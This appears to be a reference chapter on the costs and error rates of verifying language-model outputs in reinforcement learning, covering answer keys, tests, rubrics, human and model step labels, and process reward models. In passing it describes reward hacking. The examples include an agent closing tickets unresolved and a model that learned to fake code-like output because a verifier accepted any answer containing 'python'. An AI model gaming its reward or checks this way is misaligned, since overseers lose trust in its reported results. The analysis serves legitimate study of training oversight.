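Economists call the landlord a principal and the farmer an agent. A principal-agent problem can arise when one party acts for another and the two have different interests or information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's 1976 account, which divides the cost of delegating into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on assurances of good conduct, and some loss remains because the agent still makes decisions the principal would not have made.

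Several writers think the comparison between workers and AI systems is imperfect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people bring their own goals to a job, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the system's goal shouldn't conflict with the designer's. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, agrees that this is a key difference. But these writers still use the comparison, because designers can't write down everything they want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that has to resolve customers' tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. An employee might do this to get home early, but the agent does it because its instruction was incomplete.

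People also understand what a contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone for each box they carry across a room. If a vase is in the way, the person walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents in organisations, which don't automatically know the standards of conduct and face no real consequences for breaking them. Language models have learned a lot of common sense from text since 2018 and would probably avoid the vase, but a reward based only on moving boxes does nothing to preserve that habit during training.

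*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defends the comparison by arguing that economists' assumption that agents maximise something may suit models better than people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. Turner's argument weakens this defence, since a model trained on an objective need not pursue it. The paper is more convincing on hidden information, because developers can't reliably tell what a model is trying to do even when they examine its internal workings.

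An overseer can also use the economics without deciding what a model wants. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) measures how agents' behaviour changes with incentives and makes no claim that they have wants or feelings. Such measurements are enough for choosing a reward, because the overseer needs to predict behaviour.

The economics of measurement applies best when the worker is a model, because Barzel's theory depends on what the buyer can observe and how much it costs to do so. Theories of effort and risk also depend on the worker's preferences. For example, a buyer can't see how much juice is inside an orange, whoever grew it.

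Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take another result about measurement from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. If only part of a job is easy to measure, a strong reward for that part can harm the rest, so a weaker reward may be better. A teacher paid by test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, an overseer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but not for helping traffic to flow, and may do better to reward speed less. The advice is the same even though the mechanism is a little different, as the teacher chooses how to divide limited time while the car's behaviour shifts through training.

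Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the work. They expect the cost of automation to keep falling as computing improves, while human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall. They also observe that AI spread first to uses such as chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can check the output in seconds. Their theory is about using AI, but an overseer training a model has to weigh the same two costs.

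### Adding up the costs

An overseer can compare rewards by adding the cost of training to the cost of the faults that remain afterwards:

**Total cost = F + m(a + k) + N·e·L**

The formula is this reference's own simplification. The table explains each term and gives invented numbers for three options: checking results with a program, paying people to check steps, and having a machine check steps. Each attempt has ten steps. Checking a step costs $0.50 with a person and $0.01 with a machine.

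| Term | Meaning | Results | Steps, by people | Steps, by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Set-up cost | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| m | Attempts needed in training | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| a | Cost of producing an attempt | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| k | Cost of checking an attempt | $0.01 | $5.00 | $0.10 |
| N | Later uses of the model | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| e | Share of uses with a fault the overseer would pay to avoid | 3% | 1% | 1% |
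| L | Loss from each fault | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| m(a + k) | Cost of training | $2,000 | $50,100 | $1,100 |
| N·e·L | Cost of faults | $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| | **Total** | **$32,000** | **$60,100** | **$11,100** |

The example assumes that checking steps teaches the model more per attempt, so the model needs a tenth as many attempts, and that checking steps prevents two thirds of the faults. Neither assumption always holds.

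Paying people to check steps adds $48,100 to the cost of training and saves $20,000 in faults, so checking results is cheaper. The saving grows with L, the cost of each fault. The two options cost the same when L is $48,100 ÷ 20,000, or about $2.41, and above that paying people to check steps is cheaper. The saving also grows with the number of times the model is used, because the formula multiplies that number by L. With L still at $1, checking steps becomes cheaper once the model has more than about 2.4 million uses.

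Whether the machine is the better choice depends on e. If the model learns to exploit the machine's mistakes, faults will become more common and e will rise. Checking steps by machine costs less than checking results only while $1,100 + $1,000,000 × e is below $32,000, so e has to stay below about 3.1%. The machine saves so little on training that it is cheaper overall only if it prevents faults almost as well as the answer key.

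A step scorer also costs money to build. If e is 1%, the overseer can spend up to $20,900 building one before checking results becomes cheaper. That would buy 41,800 human labels at $0.50 each.

Under the formula, noise also adds more to the bill when each attempt is expensive. Suppose random errors reduce J to 0.7, and the number of attempts needed rises in proportion to 1/J, or by about 43%. That would add about $860 to the cost of checking results, at $0.02 per attempt, and more than $21,000 to the cost of having people check steps, at $5.01 per attempt.

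### Which terms are known and which are guesses

The cost of producing an attempt, a, and the cost of checking it, k, are the easiest to measure. A developer can read them from bills for computing and labour, or measure them in a short trial. Memory is part of a. Huang and colleagues point out that if each workspace needs 4 gigabytes, running 256 attempts at once takes about a terabyte. Set-up costs are also fairly easy to estimate for anyone who has built a similar system.

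The number of attempts, m, is harder to estimate. The developer knows it for certain only after training, and a trial on a small model may not predict it well for a large one. N is a forecast of how much people will use the model, so it has the usual problems of a sales forecast.

The share of faulty uses, e, is mostly a guess. Published error rates for verifiers don't supply it, because they measure the verifier's mistakes rather than the finished model's faults. Gupta and Joshi also found that almost all of these rates come from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a model's outputs keep changing during training. Reward hacking makes e even harder to estimate, because some of the faults it causes may appear in work that the training tasks never covered.

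L is also a guess, and because it is an average, very different losses can give the same figure. A loss of $1 per fault could mean that every fault wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, or that one fault in 10,000 costs $10,000 and the rest cost nothing. An overseer who can't estimate L can still calculate the value at which the choice changes. In the example that value is $2.41, and for many tasks it is easy to tell whether faults cost more or less than that on average.

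## Estimating what it costs to check results

In the cost formula, the set-up cost F and the cost k of checking an attempt depend on how the overseer checks results. The table lists six ways to check them, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Way of checking | What has to exist first | What each check takes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an answer key | Questions with known answers and a program to compare them | A little computing | Seconds |
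| Running tests | A test suite and a safe place to run code | Enough computing to run the program | As long as the tests take |
| Formal proof checker | The problem, stated in a formal language | Computing, and a proof in the same language | Often seconds or minutes |
| Model with a rubric | A list of weighted criteria for each question | A call to a language model | Seconds or minutes |
| Expert | Someone who could have done the work | Paid hours | Hours or days |
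| Waiting for events | A question that events will settle clearly | Little besides the wait | Up to years |

Checking results against an answer key takes very little computation. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) ran four widely used matching programs on ordinary processors, with a limit of five seconds per check. Xin rewrote known right answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection had to be a mistake. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Many of the rejections had trivial causes, and 93% of one program's were due to spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Another program accepted some wrong answers because it ignored differences of up to one part in 10,000. It accepted 10,001, for example, when the answer was 10,000.

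Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the rates in training will differ. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, matching programs rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. The programs seldom accepted wrong answers in mathematics.

Tests tend to have the opposite problem, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. According to the same survey, the original tests for a set of short Python exercises accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected, though only about half of those programs were wrong. On a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, an automated search found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled. Having a language model write the tests is cheap, but 61.9% of the tests in one batch rejected the known correct repair.

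A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks that flagged 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. The set-up cost therefore has to include checking that the formal statements match the intended problems.

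### Rubrics for work with no single right answer

There is no answer key for a good letter to a patient, so a rubric lists weighted criteria instead, and a language model judges whether each one is met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the reward by adding the weights of the desirable criteria an attempt meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then dividing by the total of all the weights.

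Suppose the letter is about a new medicine. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining the dose, 3 for listing warning signs, 1 for plain language and 4 for not telling the patient to stop other medicines. A letter that meets every criterion except listing the warning signs scores (5 + 1 + 4) ÷ 13, or about 0.77.

Each question needs its own rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, sorting the criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls. This takes about one model call per question, and the reference answer is likely to be the expensive part. However, Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored lower on HealthBench, a test of medical answers (32.0, compared with 35.9 for models whose rubrics were written with them).

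A rubric's cost can be divided only among the attempts at its own question. If an expert charged $100 to write a reference answer and check the rubric, and the model made 24 attempts at the question, the rubric would add just over $4 to each attempt. The 100,000 attempts in the earlier example would need about 4,200 rubrics, costing roughly $417,000. These prices are invented, like the earlier ones, but at similar prices the rubrics would cost far more than the $2,000 for the rest of the training.

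The judge also makes mistakes. Measured against a panel of stronger models, a weak judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Even after a model was trained with a strong judge, other judges that saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

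Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes using them in mathematics to mark down faulty reasoning that checking the final answer would miss.

### Experts make mistakes too

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Most of the measurement effort therefore went into the answer key. To make answers easy to check, the team asked for numbers instead of formulas, because the same formula can be written in many ways and a language model comparing them would add errors.

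With web search and other tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every case the corrected solution matched the model's answer. Training a model with the original answer key would have penalised these correct answers at each attempt.

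The team also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and widened the answer key to accept the choices the models had made. Checking disagreements finds this kind of fault, but not mistakes that the expert and the model share. As models overtake the people who write the keys, more of the remaining disagreements are likely to be due to errors in the key.

Some results can't be checked sooner, however much an overseer spends. An election forecast can't be scored until the election happens, and by then training may have changed the model that made the forecast. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested a much shorter delay by training a small model on attempts that were up to 32 updates old. With a cap on the influence of outdated attempts, the delay did not measurably reduce accuracy. Without the cap, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points.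 The experiment does not show what a delay of months would do.

### How random errors multiply the attempts needed

If b is the share of good results that the verifier rejects and f is the share of bad results that it accepts, the reward gap in Rad and colleagues' model is J = 1 − f − b. The overseer pays for attempts, so the added cost of a smaller gap depends on how many more attempts it requires.

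Suppose that writing down both page numbers before subtracting raises a model's success rate on problems like Jo's from 50% to 60%. With a perfect verifier, the average reward is 0.60 for attempts that include this step and 0.50 for those that don't. If f is 0.1 and b is 0.2, these averages become 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52 and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, while the rewards of individual attempts vary about as much as before.

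A reward that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has a variance of q(1 − q). Let d be the true difference in success rates, and q₁ and q₂ the average rewards with and without the habit. For the difference in average reward to equal two standard errors, the training program needs n attempts of each kind, where:

n = 4 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] ÷ (J × d)²

That comes to 196 attempts of each kind with the perfect verifier and 406 with the noisy one. The numerator hardly changes, so the number of attempts grows with 1/J², which is about 2.04 when J is 0.7.

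The earlier cost example assumed growth by a factor of 1/J, or 43%. That fits Rad and colleagues' equations, which describe the average update and leave out chance variation in the model's attempts. Where this variation limits learning, 1/J² is the better estimate. The noise would then add about $2,080 instead of $860 to the cost of checking results, and about $52,000 instead of $21,000 to the cost of having people check steps.

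The same factor appears in the theory of learning from labelled examples. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², a classical bound that *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) takes as its baseline. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that such labels are still usable because random errors preserve the expected ranking of the candidate rules, so the best rule still ranks first if there is enough data.

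Doubling is a good estimate only when the model succeeds about half the time. The table applies the equation to an easier and a much harder problem:

| Verifier | Attempts of each kind, success rising from 50% to 60% | Attempts of each kind, success rising from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 196 | 1,180 |
| Rejects 10% of right answers | 245 | 1,313 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 236 | 9,936 |
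| Accepts 10% of wrong and rejects 20% of right answers | 406 | 16,045 |

If only 1% of attempts succeed, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. An overseer training a model on very hard problems should therefore put more effort into avoiding false acceptances than false rejections.

Published error rates can be used directly in the rule. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a matching program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J is 0.896 and the number of attempts rises by about 25%. A language model doing the same check rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.5 and the number of attempts roughly quadruples.

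### Training with noisy verifiers

Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and reversed some of the verifier's verdicts at random. With 10% reversed, J is 0.8, so the inverse-square rule requires 56% more attempts. Hou kept the number of attempts the same, but two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from clean rewards. With 30% reversed, the rule requires more than six times as many attempts, yet two runs kept 61% and 83% of the improvement on a separate set of questions.

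These losses are smaller than the rule might suggest, but the rule measures useful information rather than progress. Learning has diminishing returns, so a model with a sixth of the information can still make much more than a sixth of the progress. Hou's explanation is that the training method rescales rewards and updates, which offsets the weaker average signal and leaves only the extra randomness.

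Random errors did much more harm when Hou used the verifier to pick the best of 32 attempts than they did in training. Reversing 10% of verdicts removed 43% of the possible gain from picking. A single wrongly accepted attempt can be the one picked, whereas training averages over many attempts.

False acceptances also tend to do more harm than false rejections. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% accuracy across six benchmarks with a clean verifier, 47.8% with 10% false rejections and 46.8% with 10% false acceptances. The differences are small, but their direction matches the arithmetic for hard problems.

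In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues added noise by reversing the rewards of a whole group of attempts at once. They also tested reversing individual attempts' rewards, again at a rate of 10%. The model's final score was then 0.863, based on only two runs, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 for clean rewards. Reversing a whole group's rewards exactly reverses that group's update to the model, which later groups can cancel out, but reversing one attempt's reward distorts the comparison within the group.

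More training can't always make up for noise. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, studied training with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The model settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. Noise weakens that pull, so the model stops closer to its starting point, and they proved that its final accuracy is strictly lower. Rad and colleagues' result, that noise changes only the speed of learning, applies to training without this penalty. Some models also do worse than either theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although J was still 0.4.

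### Errors that don't average out

The derivation assumes that f and b are fixed and the same for every attempt. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word, and 1% of wrong attempts contain it. An audit before training would give f = 0.01 and J = 0.99, which looks excellent. But wrong attempts with the word earn 1 and those without it earn 0, so training makes the word more common. Once every attempt contains it, f is 1 and J is 0. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a model trained with a verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" learned to write code-like text with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards.

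An error that depends on the attempt doesn't always grow this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used tests with naturally occurring gaps. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps inflated the training reward, but false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps and accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected.

Errors can also depend on the question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight attempts at the same question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between failures within a group, although differences in difficulty may explain part of it. Taken at face value, that correlation would make eight checks as informative as about 1.7 independent ones, or 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53). Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question was repeated, which does not reproduce the effect of an answer key that is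 wrong every time.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the damage from wrong answer keys. Their team took 600 items from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them (62%). One person proposed each correction and another checked it. Models trained on the original items were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

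For mathematics, Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key, which rewarded the model for mistakes it was already prone to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier researchers had found much smaller losses with the same supposedly wrong answers. When Zhu and Kang checked those answers, they removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct.

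### The price of a better verifier

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes some figures for the time and money needed to reduce errors. One team used a small language model to recheck only the answers that a matching program had rejected. This added 6% to the time for each training step and raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Another combination of a matching program and a model added 25.7% to training time for a gain of 2.3 points. A verifier that was far more accurate than a standard matching program improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. An automated process fixed 9 of 11 programming tasks with exploitable tests for $3.60.

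## Estimating what it costs to check steps

Checking an attempt's steps means judging each one. When the steps are in English, an overseer can get those judgements from people, from restarting the model at each step, from a second model acting as judge, or from result labels alone.

In the cost formula, the set-up cost F includes judgements bought once to train a step scorer, while k, the cost of checking an attempt, includes judgements bought for every attempt during training.

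### Paying people to label steps

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released in 2023. Lightman and colleagues first had labellers judge several versions of each next step and write their own if all of them were wrong. Many of the versions were repetitive, and this method produced only about 5% of the data. For the rest, a model wrote whole solutions, and a labeller read each one only up to the first wrong step.

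Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test problems. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds and removed labellers whose work got worse. Labellers saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

The team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing test questions and unfinished tasks left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, so the team collected about 1.36 labels for each one it used. At the earlier example's invented price of $0.50 per label, collecting them all would cost about $543,000. With that set-up cost, a step scorer would beat checking results in the example only if people used the model more than about 27 million times. Other developers can download PRM800K for free, but it covers only competition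 mathematics.

Stopping at the first wrong step saves labour. A labeller reads step t only if all t − 1 steps before it are right. If each step is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of that is q to the power t − 1. The expected number of steps checked in a solution of n steps is therefore:

1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q)

With early stopping, ten steps and q = 0.9, the labeller checks 6.5 steps on average, and the cost per attempt falls from $5.00 to $3.26. In the earlier example, people were worth paying if each fault cost more than $2.41. Early stopping lowers that threshold to about $1.53. The saving shrinks as the model improves, because at q = 0.99 the labeller still reads 9.6 of the ten steps on average. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, early stopping loses no information, since every step after the first major mistake counts as wrong.

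Choosing which solutions to label can save more. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current step scorer. The scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels were likely to improve it. They estimated that each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The estimate comes from a simulation in which a large step scorer supplied the labels in place of people, who would have cost too much.

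Harder problems need more expensive labellers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, using 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school to Olympiad level. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but still hesitated over the harder problems until the team gave them reference solutions. At least three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, and it discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. The published agreement rates imply between five and six expert readings for each solution kept.

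The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which a model finds the first error and the percentage of sound solutions it passes. The score is low if either percentage is low, so a model that passes every solution gets 0.

### Restarting from each step

Monte Carlo labelling scores each step the way VinePPO does, by how many continuations from that step reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, made this a common way to produce training data for step scorers. The label can be "soft", meaning the share of continuations that succeed, or "hard", meaning the step counts as correct if at least one succeeds.

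*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, are needed to check a solution's steps. The average solution had 8.8 steps and 625 tokens. A continuation averages about half the length of a full solution, because it can start early or late. Eight continuations from every step therefore take about 22,100 tokens, or 35 times the length of the solution.

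OmegaPRM, another 2024 method, uses a binary search to reduce the number of restarts. If continuations from the middle of a solution can still succeed, it searches for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. In a ten-step solution with a wrong answer, it has to test at most four positions.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that repeating the procedure could produce a different count, and that a scorer trained on the estimates may learn the noise. In the earlier version of Jo's problem, the backwards subtraction lowered the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6. With eight continuations from each point, the standard error of that difference is about 0.2, so a drop of 0.3 could easily be chance. For the drop to equal two standard errors, you need 15 continuations from each point, or 100 if the drop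 is only from 0.9 to 0.8.

Large datasets of this kind contain a lot of repetition. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied one for reasoning about images, with 16 continuations for each of 3.17 million steps, or about 51 million in total. They selected a tenth of the solutions, favouring those that mixed right and wrong steps and had reliable labels. A scorer trained on that tenth matched one trained on the full dataset. Selecting the solutions this way requires labelling the whole dataset first, so it saves training time but not labelling. But a scorer trained on a random tenth did only about 4% worse, so someone building a new dataset could label far fewer steps with little loss in performance.

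### Asking a model to judge

A strong language model can read a solution and report the first wrong step. Duan and colleagues used QwQ-32B for this, an open model that reasons at length before answering. It wrote about 1,920 tokens per solution. That is three times the length of the solution, but less than a tenth of the tokens that eight restarts per step would take.

A worked solution can make steps easier to judge. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), a model compared each step with a worked solution and judged all the steps in one pass. A tree search, which is a more elaborate form of Monte Carlo labelling, used 2.3 times as many tokens. Someone has to supply the worked solutions, which is easy for textbook exercises but hard for research problems.

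Duan and colleagues' own method, ActPRM, reduces the number of solutions that need a judge. Their step scorer has several output layers, each of which estimates the probability that a step is right. The scorer is uncertain about a step in either of two cases:

- The average estimate is between 0.05 and 0.95.
- The standard deviation of the estimates is above 0.005.

ActPRM sends a solution to the judge only when the scorer's output is uncertain for at least one step up to and including the first one it marks as wrong. An average score of 0.80 would trigger a judgement, and so would an average of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.01, because the layers' scores differ too much.

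The team first tested the rule on 100,000 solutions. With half the labels, ActPRM scored 67.3 on ProcessBench, the same as a scorer trained on all of them and 3.3 points more than one trained on a random half. The team then used the rule to select 563,030 of 1,061,763 new solutions and labelled those. The resulting scorer reached 75.0.

Each time ActPRM skips a solution, it saves 1,920 tokens of judging but wastes the 625 tokens that a model used to write it. Those 625 tokens aren't wasted if the solutions are training attempts that the developer needs anyway.

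Duan and colleagues also estimated what two rival datasets had cost to label. They put the data for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM at over 2³⁴ generated tokens (17.2 billion) and the data for UniversalPRM at over 2³² (4.3 billion). The table applies their formulas, with an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens:

| Scorer | Solutions labelled | Method | Tokens | Cost | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
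| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 860,000 | Eight restarts per step and one judgement | 20.7 billion | $20,700 | 73.5 |
| UniversalPRM | 690,000 | Four judgements | 5.3 billion | $5,300 | 74.3 |
| ActPRM | 624,000 | One judgement | 1.2 billion | $1,200 | 75.0 |

The costs are proportional to the price of tokens. They are also calculated using the same price for every token, although a token from a large judge costs more than one from a small model finishing its own solution.

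At these prices, an overseer may not need to build a step scorer at all. In the earlier example, rewarding steps took 10,000 attempts. Having the judge read all of them would take about 19 million tokens, or $19, compared with $1,200 to label ActPRM's training data. QwQ-32B also scores 81.6 on ProcessBench, higher than the scorer trained on its labels. Building a scorer makes more sense for long training runs or when speed matters, because it reads a solution in one pass without generating any text.

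### Deriving step scores from results

The cheapest method needs no judgements of steps. The developer copies the result label to every step and trains a scorer to predict it. Suppose 100 attempts share their first two steps, and 90 of them reach the right answer. The scorer is trained on the same text with the label 1 ninety times and 0 ten times, so predicting 0.9 gives the smallest average squared error. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) proves that, in general, the best prediction is the chance that the model will finish correctly from that point. Restarts estimate the same chance. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, note that copying labels uses data more efficiently but gives less accurate estimates.

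Implicit process rewards also start from result labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes the usual form, which compares a model trained on those labels with a fixed reference model:

score of a step = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the step scores add up to a score for the whole solution. Training raises that total for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. If the trained model gives a step half the probability that the reference model does, the step's score is −0.69β. PRIME, a training method from 2025, keeps updating a scorer of this kind on the model's latest attempts and needs only their results as labels.

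The table compares the price of a judgement on one step, using $0.50 per human label, $1 per million tokens and Duan and colleagues' average solution:

| Source | What one step takes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One label | $0.50 |
| Monte Carlo | About 2,500 tokens | $0.0025 |
| Model as judge | About 220 tokens | $0.0002 |
| Result labels | A share of one check against the answer key | Almost nothing |

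### A good chance of success is not a valid step

These methods don't all measure the same thing. People and model judges assess whether a step is valid, while Monte Carlo labels and implicit rewards estimate whether the attempt will end well. In Barzel's terms, an overseer who uses those estimates is still measuring output, only at more points, so any errors in the answer key carry over to the step scores.

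In Jo's problem, each continuation after the backwards subtraction still has a 0.6 chance of reaching 4. The chance that all eight fail is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, so a hard label almost always counts the subtraction as correct even though it is wrong. Using more continuations makes that mistake even more likely.

The opposite mistake is common on hard problems. Suppose a sound first step leaves a weak model with a 5% chance of finishing correctly. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the step is labeled as wrong.

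*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Using larger models did not improve agreement, partly because a capable model can correct an earlier mistake, so the mistaken step can be labeled correct. When a second model identified these corrections and the researchers stopped counting them as successes, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

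Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same model on labels from three sources. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, tested the resulting scorers on ProcessBench and on picking the best of eight solutions:

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench average | School problems | Hardest problems | Right answers when picking |
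|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Monte Carlo labels worked best on school problems and worst on the hardest ones, perhaps because results are a good guide to steps only when right answers seldom come from bad reasoning. In Zheng and colleagues' annotations, 3.5% of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step on the school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest.

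The ranking reverses for picking, though the differences are small and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. Picking is measured by right answers, so rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake doesn't improve a scorer's result. An overseer who tests step scorers only by picking could buy the wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues also tested scorers on solutions with right answers but wrong steps, like the attempt at Jo's problem. Averaged over four sets of problems, a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of cases, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Two scorers based on implicit rewards found it in 23.5% and 27.4%.

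This comparison's finding that human labels beat a judge's is out of date. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench. Later in 2025, Duan and colleagues found that 100,000 solutions labelled by QwQ-32B produced a better scorer than PRM800K did, at 67.3 against 57.5. They attribute the gain to the variety of their solutions, which came from 100,000 different problems, so the result doesn't show that QwQ-32B's labels were more accurate than people's.

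Cheap labels become more useful when a judge checks them. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge put the first error in the same place. A scorer trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, was far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Xie and colleagues raised their scorer's result from 30.4 to 44.3 by correcting labels with a judge, and to 57.4 by also repeatedly replacing labels that conflicted strongly with the scorer's predictions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low score for a scorer trained on pseudo-labels and concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

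An estimate of success can still be useful. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, cites evidence that the validity of past steps and the chance of future success may be unrelated, so each could add information the other lacks. Chen and colleagues found that a scorer trained on validity was better at detecting errors early in a solution, while one trained on the chance of success was better later. A scorer trained on both did better than either. However, detecting errors well does not guarantee that a scorer will improve a model trained on its scores.

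### How well step scorers find errors now

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reported a ProcessBench score of 75.8 for a scorer with 14 billion parameters. ActPRM scored 75.0 in 2025, and the Qwen group's 72-billion-parameter scorer reached 78.3 in January of that year. Specialised scorers have become smaller, but their best scores have hardly changed. General models can do better. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, scored 87.9 as a judge, and today's strongest models would probably score higher.

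On the hardest ProcessBench problems, the 14-billion-parameter GPRM wrongly flagged errors in 21.7% of correct solutions, so an overseer using it as a reward would penalise many correct solutions. It also missed or misplaced the first error in 27.5% of flawed solutions.

GPRM reads the rest of the solution before judging a step, because reasoning models often try an idea, notice a problem and go back. A scorer that sees only the earlier steps may mistake this exploration for an error. In the paper's analysis, showing the scorer the later steps reduced the share of misplaced errors from 37.6% to 15.7%. In training, this needs no extra generation if the overseer scores the steps after the attempt is finished. But GPRM also writes an analysis of each step, so it takes more compute to run than a scorer that only outputs a number.

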